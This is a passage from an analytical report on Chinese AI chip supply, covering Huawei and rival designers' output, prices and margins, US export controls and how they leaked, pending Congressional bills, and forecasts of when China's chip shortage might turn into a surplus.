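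These estimates are uncertain, and past ones have varied a lot. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, and SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish 200,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 matches McGuire's deliberately aggressive case. For 2026, McGuire's two cases are one million and two million, while Huawei reportedly expects 1.5 million. Even at the edges of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's.

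The weakest part of the estimate is the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, since in late November no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Without those chips the total would be about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Some 950DTs do exist, and in September Huawei and China Telecom's Shanghai branch opened a cluster with room for 1,024 of them, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

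Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, based on orders it already had. At January prices, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about $12.5 billion. At September prices, 320,000 950DTs would add another $12 billion. Either Huawei will sell far more than it forecast in the spring, or it will make fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates, or its biggest customers get large discounts.

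Demand far exceeds all of these figures. TrendForce reports that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year, and the cards would cost about $6 billion at the September price.

### Rivalry among Chinese designers

The latest results of Huawei's Chinese rivals show fast growth from a small base:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue (million yuan) | Growth on a year earlier | Profit or loss on main business (million yuan) |
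|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Third quarter | 3,531 | 104% | 1,358 |
| Moore Threads | Third quarter | 1,552 | 1,774% | 20 |
| MetaX | Third quarter | 1,500 | 367% | 308 |
| Enflame | Third quarter | 1,212 | 395% | −122 |
| Biren | First half | 1,236 | 1,998% | −377 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | First half | 946 | 192% | About −650 |

The Cambricon figures come from the company's own *2026年第三季度报告* (寒武纪, 2026). The MetaX and Enflame results come from *国产GPU三季报暴增1773%* (RFID世界网, 2026), and the Moore Threads results from *摩尔线程第三季度扭亏，季度末存货超过前三季度营收* (郑, 2026). The Biren and Iluvatar figures come from *营收爆发、盈利分化、高研发投入 国产GPU上市公司步入“业绩兑现”关键期* (冯, 2026), which compares half-year accounts. The Enflame and Biren losses are for each company as a whole. The Iluvatar loss is its reported profit minus a gain on shares it owns in another chip company.

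The first four companies together earned about $1.2 billion in the third quarter, roughly 1% of what Nvidia's data centre business earned in a similar period.

Gross margins are the best evidence on whether these companies have begun a price war, because a seller's margin shrinks when it cuts prices faster than its costs fall. Cambricon's margin was 56.5% in the third quarter, up 1.3 percentage points in three months, according to 中财网's *寒武纪毛利率提升存货过百亿 订单能见度高进入收获期* (2026). Biren's margin rose to 42.7% in the first half. If prices were rising only because of costs, margins would tend to shrink, so these increases suggest that buyers are competing harder than sellers.

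Iluvatar CoreX is the exception. Its gross margin fell from 50.1% to 17.2% in a year, while revenue from its chips for running models grew more than sevenfold. It may have sold them at low prices to win a large customer or paid more for memory, but the reports do not show which. Iluvatar has since raised its prices, and Reuters reports that it doubled its planned 2026 shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips. It also ran short of stock and diverted chips set aside for its own use, which would be unusual for a company in a price war.

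Chinese designers also have less room to cut prices than Nvidia. If Cambricon's costs stayed the same and its margin fell to 20%, its prices would fall by 46%. Biren's would fall by 28%, and Iluvatar's margin is already below 20%. A price collapse would therefore need cheaper memory and better yields as well as competition.

Supply is now too short for that competition. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found that Chinese demand for AI computing grew by 417% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while effective supply grew by 128%. If the two had been equal a year earlier, supply would now cover only about 44% of demand. Zhang Mingxing, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University who co-founded an AI company, said in October that buyers would take almost every Chinese chip that could be made. He expects the shortage to ease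 only in 2028 or 2029, according to 金融界's *多家国产AI芯片公司三季报营收高增，章明星称“国产芯片不愁卖* (2026).

Huawei's customers have few alternatives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the spring that the company's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero, and Beijing's purchasing rules favour domestic chips.

The chip designers compete for parts instead of customers. Cambricon held 11.7 billion yuan of inventory at the end of September, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Moore Threads' inventory also exceeded its nine-month revenue. MetaX had paid suppliers 2.3 billion yuan in advance, equal to 82% of its nine-month revenue, and its operations used 1.3 billion yuan of cash in the same period, according to 凤凰网's *暴跌超50%！1800亿GPU巨头，最新财报来了* (2026).

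These inventories could turn the shortage into a price war if demand weakened, because the companies would need to sell chips quickly to recover their cash. Their plans also depend on rapid growth. *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026) reports that Cambricon has set a target of at least 100 billion yuan in revenue over 2026 to 2028. Analysts expect 15.5 billion in 2026, so Cambricon would have to average about 42 billion a year over the next two years. Several rivals have similar ambitions and have raised enough money from share sales to pursue them for some time. Biren, for example, raised about HK$7 billion in July.

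### Sales abroad

Huawei has only begun to sell Ascend computing outside China. In late 2025, McGuire found no evidence of a large AI data centre abroad owned and run by a Chinese company. In June 2026, Huawei was still considering Ascend chips for Latin America (Patrick 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Huawei has also explored sales in Egypt.

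Malaysia's government could become the first to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reported in September, citing Bloomberg, that it was considering the 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). Malaysia had signed nothing, and the US government had warned that using the 910C anywhere could break US export rules. The whole budget would buy about 30,000 cards at the September price, or 7% of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

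South Korea will be a harder test because its companies can buy Nvidia's best chips. Huawei planned to launch its AI chips there in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*). It claimed that the 950PR runs models 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20 at a quarter of the cost (Uko, 2026, *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*). But the H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, with less than a sixth of the H200's processing power. A Korean buyer would compare the 950PR with the B300, which offers twice as much computing per dollar as the 950PR at September prices.

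Huawei can also sell computing abroad without exporting cards. On 30 November its cloud business opened its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers, two months after the Chinese launch, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). ServerNews describes a cluster of 950DTs in the Chinese port city of Shantou, beside a landing station for undersea cables. Foreign users send their data to the cluster, which runs the model and returns the answers by cable. Chinese companies call this "token export", after the small pieces of text that AI models process.

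A future Chinese surplus could reach foreign customers this way even if their governments kept the chips out, as long as the customers were willing to send their data to China. So far the amounts are small. The Shantou project cost 1 billion yuan, which would buy at most 4,000 950DTs at the September price.

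## Export controls on chips, memory and chipmaking tools

Huawei can charge more than Nvidia for the same amount of computing because American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. Other American rules stop TSMC from making Huawei's dies, and stop Samsung and SK Hynix from selling Huawei fast memory. Dutch and Japanese rules help keep the best chipmaking machines away from SMIC. China's own measures also push its companies towards Chinese chips and tools.

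The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. For the most sensitive ones it starts from a "presumption of denial", which in practice is a ban. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to many goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 the first Trump administration used it to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. The rule could be applied to TSMC because its factories contain American machines.

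By 9 December 2026 the rules left Chinese companies in roughly this position:

| Item | Largely closed to Chinese buyers | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia's Blackwell and anything stronger | H200-class chips, with a licence |
| Computing rented abroad | More than about 760 H100s' worth per data centre | Smaller amounts |
| HBM | Every generation after HBM2 | HBM2, but not for AI chips |
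| Lithography | EUV and the newer DUV machines | Older DUV machines, for some factories |
| Other chipmaking tools | The most advanced etching and deposition tools | Most bonding tools, and general tools for older factories |
| Repairs and parts | Work by American firms at advanced factories | Work by ASML and Tokyo Electron |

### AI chips

The rules of October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling China its A100 and H100 chips. They set limits on two things together, a chip's processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia got round them by slowing the links, and sold the resulting H800 to Chinese companies for about a year. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of links and judged chips mainly by a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

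TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 does about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2023 limit was 4,800, and lower for very dense chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 but faster memory than the H100. The rule didn't limit memory speed, so the H20 was still useful for running models.

The second Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision that summer. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. According to Loveless, in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, the US government's cut of these sales is 25%.

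The new policy took effect on 15 January 2026 with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B300 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 54,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

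- The exports must not delay orders from American customers or use foundry capacity that those customers need.
- Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Nvidia would find the first condition hard to meet during a shortage, because TSMC makes the H200 with much the same process as Blackwell. The second condition could still allow large sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send 500,000 to China, which would provide more than half as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. Licence applications for companies with Chinese parents still face a presumption of denial outside China, so a Chinese company could in theory get a licence for H200s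 in Beijing but not for its data centre in Malaysia.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). But the plan needed willing buyers in China, and when BIS issued the rule, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was already saying that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

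### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies could still use Nvidia's best chips by renting them in other countries, since the chips never entered China. On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this route, effective four days later. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies if an owner buys chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones.

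Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of smuggling, though most sales to American-owned buyers there are exempt. At the same time BIS formally scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license AI chips worldwide, which it had never enforced.

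The rule probably makes Chinese chips more expensive in the short run. A Chinese AI company that loses access to the Nvidia chips it rents in Malaysia has to wait for Ascend chips instead, and Chinese designers were already unable to meet demand.

### High-bandwidth memory

Until December 2024, Chinese companies could buy most HBM. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) ended that. The rule covers Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron, because the two South Korean companies make their memory with American equipment.

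CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains the test, which divides a memory stack's bandwidth by its area. The limit is 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. For a stack covering 110 square millimetres, that allows up to 363 gigabytes a second, while HBM4 delivers about 2,500. In practice only HBM2, which came out in 2016, falls below the limit. The manufacturer must sell it directly to the user, who can't put it in AI chips.

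The memory in Huawei's 910C was only just over the export limit. Its eight stacks supply 3.2 terabytes a second, or 400 gigabytes a second each. If each stack covers 110 square millimetres, that is about 3.6 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. HBM2, which China can still legally buy, supplies about 256 gigabytes a second per stack. Even if Huawei found a way to use it, the chip would have roughly a third less bandwidth and be much slower.

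### Chipmaking tools

BIS divides chipmaking tools into two groups. For tools useful only for advanced chips, it bans sales to all of China. A much larger group of tools can make either advanced or older chips, and BIS restricts those according to the buyer and the intended use. American toolmakers can therefore keep selling to Chinese factories that make older chips.

The nationwide ban covers EUV machines, DUV machines at least as good as ASML's NXT:2000i, and some advanced etching and deposition tools. In December 2024 BIS added tools for making the vertical connections in HBM. It also restricted more general-purpose equipment, with the stated aim of making multi-patterning harder.

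The same rule extended American jurisdiction to any chipmaking tool that contains a chip made with American equipment, or nearly every such tool in the world. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said she had to be sure that China "can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans". CSIS points out that Chinese firms in China can ignore the rule, so it mainly affects companies in allied countries, which could face heavy penalties.

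The Netherlands and Japan have their own lists of controlled tools. The American rule exempts exports from both countries as long as their governments apply equivalent controls, but it does not exempt exports from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel, all of which supply equipment or parts.

Some Chinese factories can still buy ASML's older NXT:1980, and the controls don't cover most machines for bonding stacked dies. HBM, advanced packaging and Huawei's LogicFolding all depend on these bonding machines, which let Chinese firms make up for weak dies by joining more of them together.

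### Servicing and parts

Lithography and etching machines need constant maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at customers' factories to adjust machines and replace parts. American toolmakers can't do this at China's advanced factories, but the Dutch and Japanese governments allow their companies to continue. Servicing can bring in up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income.

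Some experts told ChinaTalk that without this help the machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this, because ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire local engineers, who could stay and work for the factories directly. Parts would be a bigger problem. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and replacements usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply them.

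A ban on servicing could raise costs without stopping production. In the earlier example, a DUV machine that runs 70% of the time can process about 1,700 wafers a month if each wafer needs 60 exposures. If slower repairs cut its running time to 50%, it would process about 1,200, and SMIC would need 40% more machines to make the same number of chips.

### How the controls leaked

Huawei's purchase of TSMC wafers through Sophgo was the most damaging known leak, because those wafers supplied the dies for most of its 910C chips. Foundries must now presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. Under the November 2026 rule, some of these designers have fewer ways to prove otherwise, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

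Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and YMTC had also set up shell companies and used partner firms to get tools by deceiving American exporters. According to TrendForce, the restrictions often applied to particular factories, so a company could openly buy a tool for an older factory and then use it at another in the same group. SemiAnalysis argued that foreign toolmakers were selling China nearly everything they made, because most tools for 7 nm production could plausibly be intended for 28 nm.

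BIS has only a few hundred staff to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, according to CSIS. It therefore relies on companies to check their own customers, even though companies lose sales when they check customers too closely.

One of the biggest weaknesses of the export controls was advance warning, which let Chinese companies stockpile HBM and chipmaking tools before the rules took effect. Because of these mostly legal purchases, Huawei's output in 2025 is poor evidence of what China can make by itself.

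American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, helped smuggle Nvidia products into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that anger over the case persuaded lawmakers in both parties to back stricter controls.

### The bills before Congress

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three measures on chips:

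- The AI Overwatch Act would ban exports of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips to prevent smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict more chipmaking equipment.

The bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips, as BIS already does under its November rule. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. None of the measures was law on 9 December, although The Business Times expected Congress to pass them within days. In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

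The proposed MATCH Act matters most for Chinese production. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, 2026) describes the April version, which would ban selling any Chinese factory cryogenic etching tools or the immersion DUV machines that SMIC uses for its densest chips. The bill would also restrict sales, servicing and technical support at every factory owned by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT or YMTC, which would stop these companies from moving tools between listed and unlisted factories. If allies made no progress towards adopting matching rules within 150 days, the Commerce Department would impose them through the foreign direct product rule.

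Congress has since weakened the bill. Tom's Hardware reported that an amendment removed etching tools from the nationwide ban, leaving only DUV machines. Chris McGuire, who endorsed the April version, told Reuters that the defence bill's text was softer than the original but would still block several important tools that China can currently buy.

The Dutch government wants to stop the MATCH Act. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Just before the text came out, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027.

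ChinaTalk describes an earlier American attempt to control what European companies sold. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American firms and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan dropped the order a few months later. The Netherlands and Japan are in a weaker position to resist, since both already accept some American control over chipmaking tools. If Congress writes the tool controls into law, it would be harder for a future president to trade them away in talks with China, as the White House has been able to do with chip controls.

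### China's own measures

Beijing has made it harder for Chinese companies to buy what the United States still allows. In 2025 Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Later that year Beijing introduced the rule on Chinese chips in state-funded data centres and the informal quota for Chinese tools in new factories.

The subsidies have also grown. The Big Fund's third round raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, half of the total the fund has committed since 2014.

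A rule that data centres must buy Chinese chips brings customers to Huawei and Cambricon, but does not help them make more chips. The tool quota brings customers to AMEC and Naura, but can raise chipmakers' costs if the Chinese tools are slower or less reliable than foreign ones. The Big Fund covers some of these extra costs.

### What the controls do to prices

The controls raise the cost of producing Chinese chips, but only by a modest share of the current price. HBM at three times the normal price adds as much as $4,300 to the cost of a 950DT, about 12% of the $37,300 Huawei was asking in September. SMIC's repeated printing steps add less because logic dies are a small part of the cost.

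The controls raise prices much more by limiting the number of chips and keeping out competitors. Nvidia's H200 shows how much difference competition could make. It has about twice the processing power of a 950DT and 20% more memory bandwidth. At the September price, matching one H200 would take $74,600 of 950DTs for processing power and about $45,000 for bandwidth. Nvidia could therefore charge $40,000 for an H200 in China and offer better value on both measures. After giving the US government 25%, it would keep $30,000 for a chip that costs about $3,500 to make.

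The cheaper 950PR would compete better with the H200. It would offer more processing power per dollar if an H200 cost more than about $24,000, but more memory bandwidth per dollar only if an H200 cost more than about $36,000. Large H200 sales would probably force Huawei to cut the price of its best chip without driving it out of the market. Beijing discourages H200 purchases to keep customers for Huawei, which makes China's AI companies pay more.

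High prices and share sales also give Chinese chip designers money to expand. If Chinese factories eventually overcome their shortages of HBM and working dies, these designers will have the money and customers to order many chips at once. The controls therefore keep prices high in the short run but may add to a surplus later.

### Do the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency?

The best evidence for critics of the controls comes from Chinese toolmakers. AMEC and Naura improved their tools at YMTC and CXMT after those two chipmakers lost access to American tools. Similarly, each program that developers adapt to Ascend chips, as DeepSeek did with V4, makes it harder for Nvidia to return to China.

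Supporters of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted them, and had set up the Big Fund by 2014. The solar industry also weakens the critics' case, because Chinese firms replaced foreign solar machinery within about a decade even though they could still buy it. The controls probably sped up the shift to Chinese etching and deposition tools, but a similar shift would have happened anyway.

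Supporters of the controls can point to what Huawei has lost. Its Ascend 950, with dies made by SMIC, has about two-thirds of the processing power of its 910C, with dies made by TSMC. If TSMC had been free to make Huawei's chips and Samsung free to supply the memory, Huawei could have offered Chinese buyers much better chips. The controls also gave China more reason to build its own chip factories, but those factories have not yet made up for the loss.

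The critics answer that China is still at an early stage, with a prototype EUV machine and samples of HBM3E. If it completes its own supply chain, the United States will lose both its influence and a large market, and the next controls will have nothing left to restrict. Patel's view that slow AI progress would favour China applies here too, since the controls help the United States most if the important advances in AI come soon.

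On prices, supporters of the controls have the stronger case until about 2030, because China is unlikely to have EUV machines in large-scale production before then. Critics have a better case over a longer period, particularly if the controls continue to leak, because leaks give Chinese companies time to replace foreign tools and the threat of a complete ban gives them a reason to. ChinaTalk argues that the risk of speeding up Chinese toolmakers is a weak argument against the MATCH Act. This is fair for lithography, where China is far behind, but less so for etching and deposition, where Chinese tools are already close to good enough.

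### Solar manufacturers could buy the machines

Western governments intervened much later in the growth of China's solar industry than they did with chips. Their duties applied to finished panels, so the duties did not raise production costs. A factory that lost American customers could sell the same panel for the same price in India or Brazil. The duties raised prices in the countries that imposed them and left more panels for buyers elsewhere.

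Controls on chipmaking tools limit the supply of chips for every customer. If SMIC can't get enough machines, it has fewer chips to sell both in China and abroad, including in countries with no tariffs.

The MATCH Act could extend these limits to mature-node chips, where Chinese firms have so far expanded fairly freely. The April version covered DUV machines for both older and advanced chips. Baumgartner's office presents the bill partly as a response to China repeating the strategy it used for solar panels and batteries. Chinese mature-node factories already have thousands of foreign machines, so a ban on new ones would leave much of today's capacity in place. A ban on servicing and parts would affect those factories too, and could raise the price of the ordinary chips used in cars and washing machines.

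## Forecasts of a Chinese surplus and what cheap AI chips would change

Shortages and export controls kept Chinese AI chips expensive in 2026, and analysts disagree about when the shortage will become a surplus. The brokerage Bernstein expects a surplus in 2028. Goldman Sachs expects China to be short of advanced wafers even in 2035, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only a fraction as much computing power as Nvidia in 2030.

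| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What it counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | July 2025 | AI chips sold in China, in dollars | Chinese market could have more chips than buyers by 2027 |
| Bernstein | Later in 2025 | The same | Supply of $91 billion and demand of $88 billion in 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | Wafers a month at 7 nm and below | Supply of 410,000 and demand of 619,000 in 2035 |
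| Epoch AI | 2026 | H100-equivalents made by Huawei | 12 to 18 million in 2030, in an optimistic case |

### Bernstein's surplus in 2028

Bernstein raised the possibility of a surplus in July 2025, in *伯恩斯坦-中国AI芯片大报告*, a report on the Chinese AI chip market. The firm expected Chinese companies to supply 55% of their home market by 2027, up from 17% in 2023. It thought supply might exceed demand by then, which would push prices down.

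That forecast relied on foreign companies supplying the other 45%. Bernstein thought Nvidia would quickly win back $10.5 billion of the $16.8 billion in H20 sales that the American ban had cost it in 2025. Instead, Nvidia's sales in China shrank to almost nothing. H200 shipments under American licences brought in less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026).

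Later in 2025, Bernstein moved its forecast date for the surplus to 2028, Zuhair reports in *China's AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*. The yearly figures come from a summary that gotodistance posted on a defence forum, in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. The technology site Aigazine gives matching figures and adds demand for 2027.

| Year | Supply from Chinese companies | Chinese demand | Supply as a share of demand |
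|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $16 billion | $37 billion | 43% |
| 2026 | $19 billion | Not given | |
| 2027 | $39 billion | $69 billion | 57% |
| 2028 | $91 billion | $88 billion | 103% |

The surplus depends on 2028, when supply is forecast to grow by 133% and demand by only 28%. If supply grew by 105% that year, as it does in 2027, it would reach $80 billion and the shortage would continue. Bernstein also expects foreign companies to keep 7% of the market, which would leave Chinese companies with about $9 billion of chips to export or store.

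Bernstein was right to expect shortages in 2026, but it probably underestimated demand. Its figures show Chinese spending on AI chips rising by 86% between 2025 and 2027, while a Chinese government institute found that demand for AI computing grew by 417% in one year. Spending normally grows more slowly than computing because computing gets cheaper, but Chinese chips became more expensive in 2026.

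Huawei's AI chips were still in short supply in the autumn. The 910C had sold out by August, and Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Huxiu reports that Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said Ascend fell far short of Chinese demand and urged suppliers to work faster.

Chinese companies could supply most of their home market and still leave a shortage. TrendForce expects them to take 90% of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Of the 4 million AI chips that reached Chinese buyers in 2025, Nvidia supplied 2.2 million and Chinese companies about 1.6 million. TrendForce expects Chinese shipments of high-end AI processors to grow by more than 83% in 2026. If shipments of all Chinese AI chips grew at that rate, they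 would rise by about 1.4 million, which is less than the 2.2 million Nvidia supplied.

### Goldman Sachs and the shortage in 2035

Goldman Sachs expects China's supply of advanced wafers to grow by 46% a year and demand by 17%, which would narrow the shortfall from 92% of demand in 2025 to 34% in 2035 (Caixin Global, *China's Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says*, 2026).

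Working backwards from the growth rate gives a supply of only about 9,000 wafers a month in 2025, far below most estimates of Chinese output. Goldman probably counts only the working part of each wafer. Its model puts SMIC's yield at 23% in 2026, 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035 (Kim, 2026, *CXMT to Be Self-Sufficient for Half of DRAM Needs by 2028*). At a 23% yield, SMIC and its rivals would process about 40,000 wafers to get the equivalent of 9,000 good ones, which fits the other estimates. On this reading, supply grows 44-fold in ten years because yields rise about 3-fold and the number of wafers processed rises about 13-fold.

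Goldman now expects China's chip industry to invest $82 billion in 2030, 79% more than it forecast a year earlier, according to Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026). If investment exceeds the new forecast by a similar percentage, the shortage could end years sooner than expected.

Beijing's goals are much more ambitious, adding up to about 600,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. At Goldman's 50% yield, that would be equivalent to 300,000 good wafers. Goldman's growth rate implies demand of about 280,000 a month that year, so meeting the target would end the shortage. The target is probably out of reach, because China would need several times as many lithography machines as it has now.

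### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Huawei would make about 1 million if it used only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese manufacturers can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing with each gigabyte, so it makes nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028, the difference in memory shrinks to 11 times, but the difference in computing per gigabyte grows to 9 times, leaving Nvidia about 100 times ahead.

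In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, described earlier, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But that would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output and more than half of Nvidia's output that year. It could be plenty for the Chinese market if demand there grew more slowly.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 looks too high, because Chinese HBM arrived later than Epoch AI assumed. In a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire expects Huawei to fall further behind, from 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

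Rhodium Group gets much larger numbers by counting only logic dies. It calculates that Chinese factories could make enough dies for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 if yields were poor and Ascend got a quarter of their 7 nm capacity. With a 50% yield and half the capacity, they could make enough for more than 6 million. Rhodium expects the supply of HBM to keep the number of finished chips lower.

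### Why a Chinese surplus could be small in the world

Bernstein's dollar forecast and Epoch AI's forecast of computing power can both come true because Chinese buyers pay so much for each unit of computing. At the September price of Huawei's 950PR, an H100-equivalent cost about $24,000, so $91 billion would buy 3.8 million. At the 950DT's price of about $75,000 per H100-equivalent, the same sum would buy 1.2 million. Even at the price of Nvidia's B300, it would buy fewer than 8 million, less than a tenth of Nvidia's likely output in 2028. China could have more AI chips than its companies wanted at those prices and still only a few per cent of the world's new computing power.

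Bernstein's figures also assume a price for each chip. If factories made more chips than customers wanted, prices would fall, and so would the dollar value of the supply. The surplus might then look small in dollars even if many chips went unsold.

The shortage Goldman forecasts includes chips for phones and other devices as well as AI chips. Bernstein's $88 billion of AI chip demand in 2028 would be 4.4 million chips at $20,000 each. SMIC could meet that demand by processing only about 15,000 wafers a month if each wafer yielded about 25 Ascend 950s, as in the earlier example. Goldman's growth rate implies total demand of about 200,000 wafers a month that year. AI companies could therefore have enough chips while phone makers were still short, as long as Beijing kept putting AI first.

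Memory supply is harder to reconcile with a surplus of AI chips in 2028. Goldman expects CXMT to meet only 40% of China's HBM demand that year, so smaller Chinese manufacturers, smugglers and slower kinds of memory would have to fill most of the gap. Bernstein's date therefore looks early, though a surplus by the end of the decade is plausible.

### A surplus from outside China

Factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could also bring prices down. *AI瓶颈大辩论* (鲍, 2026) describes a September podcast debate between the analysts Jay Goldberg and Ben Bajarin. Both agree that a chip factory or packaging line takes two to three years to build. Suppliers committed to large expansions only after Nvidia, Broadcom and the cloud companies placed long-term orders around the start of 2026, so most of the new output will arrive in 2028.

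Goldberg expects a glut. TSMC is building nearly 20 factories and packaging plants, and Micron is building seven memory factories. Customers who fear a shortage also order the same chips from several suppliers, then cancel the extra orders when deliveries speed up. Because factories have huge fixed costs, Goldberg thinks that chipmakers will cut prices to keep them busy and that Nvidia's margin will fall too.

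Bajarin expects demand in 2028 to still exceed supply by 5% to 10%, because video, audio and longer chains of reasoning use far more computing than text. Bajarin also argues that the shortage of parts prevents companies from building too many data centres.

The memory industry's repeated gluts support Goldberg's forecast. But the shortage Bajarin forecasts is small enough that a modest fall in AI spending would turn it into a surplus, so the two forecasts are closer than they seem.

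Such a glut would lower prices everywhere, since Nvidia can sell in most countries. It would also hurt Chinese exporters, because Huawei's chips are already poor value compared with the B300 and a cheaper B300 would make them even harder to sell abroad.

### Fast and slow AI progress

Whether China ever gets a large surplus depends partly on how quickly AI improves. In the interview with Dylan Patel, the host Dwarkesh Patel summed up the argument as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins".

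Dylan Patel argues that American companies have an advantage because their revenue from AI already pays for more AI. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $4 billion in January 2026 and by $6 billion in February. Patel expected Anthropic and OpenAI to have about 10 gigawatts of computing each by the end of 2027, while Chinese AI companies were growing far more slowly. Chinese developers also train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. This gets harder as American companies sell finished work and hide the reasoning behind it.

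Patel's case for China starts with American companies earning disappointing returns on nearly $1 trillion of data centre spending in a year. They would have built too much too soon, giving China time to complete a domestic supply chain and then outproduce everyone else.

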